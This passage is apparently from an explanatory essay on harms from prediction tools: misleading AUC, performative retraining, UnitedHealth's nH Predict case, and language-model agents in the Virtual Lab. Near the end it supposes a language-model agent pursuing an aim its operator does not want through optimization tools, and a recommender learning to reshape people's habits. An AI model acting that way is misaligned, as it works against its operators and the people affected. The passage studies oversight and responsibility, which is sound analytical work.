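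A common way to judge such a model is its AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures *discrimination*, or how well the model separates people with different outcomes. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

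When the centre treats everyone, 120 patients survive and 80 die, which makes 120 × 80 = 9,600 possible pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, which is true of 80 × 60 = 4,800 pairs. In another 80 × 20 + 40 × 60 = 4,000 pairs, both patients come from the same group, so their predictions tie. This gives

AUC = (4,800 + ½ × 4,000) / 9,600 = 0.71

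After the change, 100 patients survive and 100 die, so there are 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them correctly, and 80 × 20 + 20 × 80 = 3,200 are ties:

AUC = (6,400 + ½ × 3,200) / 10,000 = 0.80

The model now looks better because 20 more people have died, all of them in the group for which it predicted worse survival.

| Whom the centre treats | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Deaths | AUC |
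|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0.71 |

The centre wanted to halve the number of treatments without shortening anyone's life, and treating only the patients with fast-growing tumours would have achieved this. Yet the policy that shortens patients' lives has the highest AUC. The model predicts how long patients will live under the existing treatment, but the centre needed to know how much difference the treatment makes.

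A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose that without a certain heart drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. If doctors start giving the drug to the high-risk group and its heart attacks fall to 20, the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC had dropped would lose a tool that had prevented 20 heart attacks.

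In van Amsterdam and colleagues' analysis, whether a higher AUC is good or bad depends on whether doctors treat patients with good or bad predictions and on whether everybody or nobody received the treatment before. In their simulations, harmful models had a higher AUC after deployment, sometimes by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. Their proofs, which assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic, establish that this kind of harm can occur but don't show how often it does. Doctors do use predictions this way, for instance to avoid overtreating lung cancer patients with poor prospects, but van Amsterdam and colleagues give no evidence that this practice has harmed anyone.

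The centre could discover the problem by checking *calibration*, or whether predicted rates match actual ones. The model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20 per cent did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay well calibrated after deployment only if it leaves treatment unchanged or changes it where treatment has no effect. A useful model is therefore bound to lose some calibration, and the loss alone doesn't distinguish benefit from harm. The centre would have to look at whether survival had gone up or down. (Retraining the model on the new records would only lower the prediction to 20 per cent.)

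The radiotherapy model met its specification. The deaths were still an accident when judged by the centre's purpose, because the centre meant to spare patients a useless treatment and instead withheld a useful one. Yet it is hard to find unintended behaviour in the model, which correctly predicted how patients would do if treated. The mistake was in the rule that turned predictions into decisions. So whether an "AI system" behaved in an unintended way can also depend on whether the system includes that rule.

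### The case against the practice itself

Wang and colleagues think harms like these are more than separate mistakes. They use the term *predictive optimization* for machine learning that predicts individuals' future outcomes for use in decisions about them. The health-care tool and the hiring model fit this definition. The antenna program doesn't, and neither does a model that predicts where crime will occur, because it concerns places rather than individuals.

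They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight particularly consequential ones in detail. They looked for seven flaws:

- Accurate predictions may lead to bad decisions, as at the radiotherapy centre.
- The target may not measure what people care about, as with health costs.
- The training data may come from a different population.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict.
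- Errors may fall more heavily on some groups.
- People may have no effective way to contest a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

For every combination of tool and flaw, Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence that the tool had the flaw.

They argue that the flaws come from the practice itself, because each arises at a step that every such tool requires, such as choosing a target or turning a prediction into a decision. Developers can repair a flaw, but the repair removes some of the tool's appeal, since companies sell these tools as a quick, cheap and objective way to use data that an organization already has. For example, finding out whether an expensive loan makes borrowers more likely to default takes an experiment and years of waiting, and a proper appeals process takes staff.

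Their discussion of hip and knee replacements shows that even an apparently sensible target can cause harm. Some economists proposed predicting which patients would die within a year of surgery, so that hospitals could give those operations to people who would live to benefit. By the economists' own estimate, giving the riskiest tenth of patients' operations to others would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year, or nearly four mistaken postponements for each futile operation avoided. Even if a hospital accepted that trade-off, its patients would probably want a say in the decision.

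Wang and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to deploy such a tool should first have to justify it. They call the practice "presumptively illegitimate" in the 2023 draft of their paper, but claim more modestly in the abstract of the 2024 journal version that it fails on its own terms. They leave out structural objections, such as calls to overhaul the criminal justice system, because an individual decision-maker can dismiss those as someone else's responsibility. If they are right, an operator can't easily excuse a harm as an accident, since the flaws are predictable, or as structural, since the operator could have declined to use the tool.

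The full set of 56 results is weaker evidence than it appears. Wang and colleagues chose the eight tools because they were consequential and widespread, and they have only partial evidence for each of the seven flaws in a life-insurance tool. They blame this mostly on companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but secrecy doesn't prove a flaw. The results also don't show how much harm each flaw does, or whether people would do better without the tool.

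### Better targets and trials

Defenders of prediction tools can reply that many of these harms have ordinary remedies. Obermeyer and colleagues say that bias from a badly chosen target can be fixed, and their work with the maker, which changed only the target and kept the same data and training process, supports this. For harms like those at the radiotherapy centre, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. With the invented numbers, such a trial would find 100 deaths per 200 patients with the model and 80 without it. Developers could also build models that predict what would happen to each patient with and without treatment.

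Neither remedy is enough by itself. A trial of the health-care tool that measured only total spending might have missed the harm to Black patients, and so might one that measured average health, if other patients had gained enough. A better target also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Health systems assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from extra care, and that assumption could be wrong even if a model predicted illness perfectly.

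Wang and colleagues accept that developers can use such methods, but say that each one moves a tool a little further from predictive optimization as they define it. To that extent, the disagreement is about words. A tool with a carefully chosen target, a successful trial and a working appeals process might satisfy both sides. It would also be slower and more expensive to build, which might make a simpler method more attractive. Wang and colleagues give the example of early COVID-19 vaccine distribution in the United States. It used rules that the public could understand and debate, giving vaccines to broad groups such as health workers and older people instead of to individuals with the highest predicted risk of death.

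They also accept that some uses need little justification, such as predicting who might want a holiday so that a travel agency can advertise to them. For more serious uses, the main disagreement is about who has to look for harm, and when. In the health-care case, outside researchers found the bias after the tool had affected millions of patients, and only because they had data that companies rarely share. Wang and colleagues' proposal would have required the maker to defend the choice of cost as a target before any hospital used the tool.

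## When a narrow optimizer stops being only a tool

People need to stay in control of a prediction tool even if its maker has justified its target. Someone has to see the tool's output, be free to reject it, and be able to change the target. NASA's engineers could do all three with their antenna software.

Other operators can lose that control. Some models retrain on data that their own predictions have altered. An organization may keep a person formally in charge while making it risky for them to disagree with the software. And language models have begun to do work that the person who sets the target used to do.

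### Models that retrain on their own effects

Companies often retrain their models because the world changes, but sometimes the model caused the change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges an applicant more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The higher rate makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts, as the radiotherapy model's predictions did. The idea is much older than machine learning, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces it to work on economic forecasting from 1928 onwards.

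Write *θ* for a model's settings and *D(θ)* for the data that the world produces when somebody uses a model with those settings. Retraining picks the settings that have the smallest average error on the data the previous model produced:

next *θ* = the *θ* with the smallest error on *D*(current *θ*)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error when each is measured on the data it produces. A model can have either property without the other.

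An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. A video site predicts how likely its subscribers are to watch its cooking videos. It promotes the videos more heavily to people with high predictions, and the promotion makes those people more likely to watch. Among subscribers who like cooking, the share of videos watched is 60 per cent plus a fifth of the percentage the model predicts. The site starts with a model that predicts 50 per cent and retrains it every month.

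| Version of the model | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 70% |
| Second | 70% | 74% |
| Third | 74% | 74.8% |
| Fourth | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

Each retraining removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 75. More generally, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Suppose that changing the settings by some amount shifts the data by at most *ε* times that amount, that *β* limits how abruptly the slope of the error measure can change, and that *γ* is the least the error measure curves upwards. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so retraining converges if *ε* is smaller than *γ*/*β*.

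If the influence is stronger, the model may never settle. An app that predicts a traffic jam might send so many drivers elsewhere that the road stays clear. The next version predicts a clear road, the drivers return, and the jam comes back. Perdomo and colleagues give a simplified example in which the retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

A stable model can still be bad for the people it affects. The bank's model could predict default rates exactly even though its own interest rates had raised them. Staff could still review and reject every prediction, but checking predictions against outcomes would give them no reason to.

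### When retraining amounts to agency

A fixed recommender fails Kenton and colleagues' test of agency because it would produce the same recommendations even if their effects changed. Simple retraining is a borderline case. If promotion stopped making people keener and they watched 70 per cent of the videos whatever the model predicted, the retrained model would settle at 70 per cent instead of 75. Its predictions would change when their effects changed, but only because retraining fits the model to last month's data, not because it selects predictions for their effects.

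The optimal prediction in the example is 83.3 per cent, even though subscribers would then watch only 76.7 per cent of the videos. If *q* is the prediction and *p* the actual share, the average squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is 0.1875 at the stable point and 0.1833 at the optimal one. Predicting too much pays off because the extra promotion makes subscribers' behaviour more uniform, and so easier to predict. Simple retraining would never stay there. It would see that people had watched 76.7 per cent, lower the prediction to match, and drift back towards 75.

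A system that tried different predictions, compared their errors and kept the best could find 83.3. It would then be changing people's habits to make them easier to predict, which meets the test of agency with respect to its own error. A recommender that learns by trial and error which videos keep people watching meets the test with respect to watching time, much as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs did with respect to profit. In each case the agent is the model together with the process that trains it, and if the operator stops the training, only a fixed model remains.

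Harm from simple retraining is closer to an accident, since nobody chose the level at which the predictions settled. It is closer to a structural harm if several companies retrain on the same people. A survey of the field, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes conditions under which the companies' models converge to a joint stable point, where no company can reduce its error by retraining alone. These cases may involve no misaligned agent until an operator learns of the harm and carries on.

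If the recommender learns by trial and error, the learning system becomes a serious candidate for the misaligned agent. It is misaligned with subscribers if it keeps them watching at their expense, even if it serves its operator perfectly. The operator is also a candidate once it knows how the system keeps people watching.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

People can also lose control of a tool whose outputs they see every day. nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to NaviHealth, a company bought in 2020 by Optum, a division of the largest American health insurer, UnitedHealth Group. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then estimates the length of stay and discharge date. Insurers have used it to manage nursing home care in Medicare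 Advantage, the privately run alternative to America's public health insurance for older people.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated the tool in 2023, in articles reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. According to internal documents they obtained, NaviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the forecast in 2022, and narrowed it to less than 1 per cent in 2023. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so ten patients with forecasts totalling 100 days could stay a total of 101 days. If three of them needed ten extra days each, the other seven would have to leave a total of 29 days early.

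Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company had fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. A training document suggested that when a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, case managers point out that the forecast already accounted for similar patients. It included the question, "Why would this patient be any different?"

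The company's physician reviewers had the final say on payment. But in 2021 staff complained in internal messages that reviewers were overturning recommendations for further care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

UnitedHealth rejects this account. It told STAT that medical directors decide when to deny coverage, based on Medicare's criteria, and that it doesn't use the tool to deny care or reward staff for doing so. NaviHealth said that the 1 per cent target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. It described the training document as a way to get evidence from nursing homes.

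Several former employees thought the forecast was useful and blamed the way managers applied it. But length of stay is also a problematic target. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost-predicting tool, told STAT that it "is not some biological variable", because it also depends on things like family support and money. If earlier patients went home because they couldn't afford to stay, the model learns to forecast shorter stays for people like them.

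Enforcing the forecast also makes it performative, meaning that it affects the outcome it predicts. If staff keep stays close to the predicted length, the predictions will look accurate whatever the patients needed. If those stays then enter the database, the next version will learn from them. NaviHealth did not tell STAT enough about its data to establish whether this happens.

### What the lawsuit could decide

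In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

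The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance contracts. A judge dismissed several other claims but let this one proceed. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the question is whether the company kept its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) alleges that the company substituted the tool for the review it had promised, and that customers therefore overpaid for their insurance. So the court may have to decide whether a person was really acting on the tool's output.

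It hasn't done so yet. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company assessed and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care, but it lets the company keep the source code private. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for claims of this kind more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the software, because the company brought in NaviHealth's services at the same time.

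UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class. An Optum spokesperson said in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the tool is only a guide and the lawsuit has no merit. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

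News reports on the case often mention a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, if insurers denied care to 100,000 patients, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. The error rate among the other 99,800 denials might be higher or lower, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but the sickest may be unable to.

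If STAT's reporting is accurate, the harm looks less like an accident and more like misuse, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad sense of unethical use, because managers who punish staff for departing from an average can expect some patients to lose care they need. The misaligned agent is then most plausibly the company, or the executives who set the target, and it is misaligned with the patients. The case managers are less plausible candidates, because anyone who replaced them would have faced the same target. If UnitedHealth's account is accurate, doctors made the decisions, and they and their employer are responsible for any wrongful denial in the usual way.

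### How often people disagree with the software

People's approval can become a formality without anyone threatening them. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington published an experiment in which 528 people chose among similarly qualified job candidates, with or without simulated AI recommendations. People who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, picked candidates of different races at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time.

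The experiment suggests that a human check is weakest against bias of this kind, because no single choice looks wrong and the pattern appears only across many choices. It doesn't show that people would accept an obviously bad recommendation. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the software, and they weren't hiring anyone for a real job. But the doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had real patients and much more information, and they also corrected little of the bias.

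An employer who requires a recruiter to approve every rejection by the hiring model may sincerely believe that a person is deciding. If the recruiter almost always agrees with the model's score, the harm is still closer to accident than to misuse, and there may be no misaligned agent. The harm moves closer to misuse if the employer sees from the figures that the recruiter never disagrees and continues to advertise the human review.

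### Language models that choose the target

So far a person has always set the target, even when nobody supervised the result. In 2025 Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described in *Nature* a system called the Virtual Lab, in which language models did much of the work of setting the target. The Virtual Lab is a team of AI agents, each a language model told to act as a particular specialist, such as an immunologist or a computational biologist. A human researcher asked the team to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

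The agents held written discussions, decided to modify existing nanobodies, and chose three specialized programs for the job. ESM scores how plausible a change to a protein is, AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how proteins fit together, and Rosetta estimates how strongly they bind. The agents wrote code to use these programs and a formula that combined the results into one score. People then made and tested the 92 resulting designs in a laboratory. Two bound better to recent variants while still binding to the original virus.

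Of the five roles around a narrow optimizer, the target-setter was the only one no longer filled entirely by a person. The researcher chose the general aim, but the agents turned it into the quantity that the search would maximize. The harm from the cost-predicting health-care tool came from this same step. People still developed the programs and acted on the results, so they could have rejected any design. If the agents had also ordered the proteins and decided how to use them, people would have lost the role of acting on the output too.

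If a laboratory report showed that the best designs also stuck to a human protein, a language-model agent in that position could add a penalty to the formula and run the search again, which the antenna program couldn't do. If it reliably made such changes, it would pass the test of agency that a design program fails. *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* similarly suggests that putting a language model that merely imitates human writing inside an outer optimization process might create an agent that uses the model as a tool.

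Such an agent doesn't need to be good at chemistry, because it can call a program that is. So the argument for treating a poisoner and his software as a combined threat also applies here. Two of the reassuring differences no longer hold, because the police can't deter a language model and an operator can run many copies of one at once. Detection may be easier, though, because the operator can record every call the agent makes to another program.

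How to classify the harm depends on where the harmful aim came from. If a poisoner tells the language model to find a toxin, the harm is misuse and the poisoner is the misaligned agent, as if he had run the search himself. If a researcher asks for a medicine and the language model writes a bad formula by mistake, the harm is an accident. But if the language model pursues something its operator doesn't want, the harm is closer to what Shah and colleagues call misalignment, which the split between misuse and accident leaves out. The language model is then the best candidate for the misaligned agent, and it is misaligned with its operator as well as with the people affected. The narrow optimizer is still a tool, but the language model is using it for its own aim. Nothing in the published account of the Virtual Lab suggests that its agents had such aims.

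### The person who removed the check

One reply is that responsibility stays with whoever gave up control. *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* argues that a tool's lack of agency "merely shifts the burden of responsibility onto the operator". Somebody at the video site scheduled the automatic retraining, and somebody at NaviHealth reportedly set the 1 per cent target. The site could have left a random group of subscribers without personalized promotion, to find out how the model affected the rest. The insurer could have given the final decision to doctors whose managers had no target for length of stay. A laboratory can require a person to approve the scoring formula before an AI agent uses it.

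The reply works well when someone deliberately weakened a check, as STAT's documents suggest NaviHealth did. It also fits Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a person with a program. An employer who penalizes employees for disagreeing with the program has in practice replaced them, even if a doctor's name is still on the letter.

It works less well when a check weakens gradually without anyone deciding to remove it. One NaviHealth case manager told STAT that they had 27 patients, and 40 during one recent week, and that it was impossible to process everything correctly. Whoever increases these caseloads may only want to save money, and may never ask how much time case managers have left to question a forecast. That person can still be negligent. But if competitors are cutting staff in the same way, an insurer that pays for slower reviews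 will have higher costs, and the harm is again closer to a structural one.

The reply also addresses who is responsible, which is a separate question from whether the recommender is misaligned. A man who lets a dangerous dog off its lead is responsible when it bites someone, but it was the dog that wanted to bite. Similarly, a company can be fully responsible for a recommender that learned to change people's habits, even though only the recommender was pursuing that change. A fine would give the company a reason to restore the check, but its engineers would still have to change what the recommender learns from.
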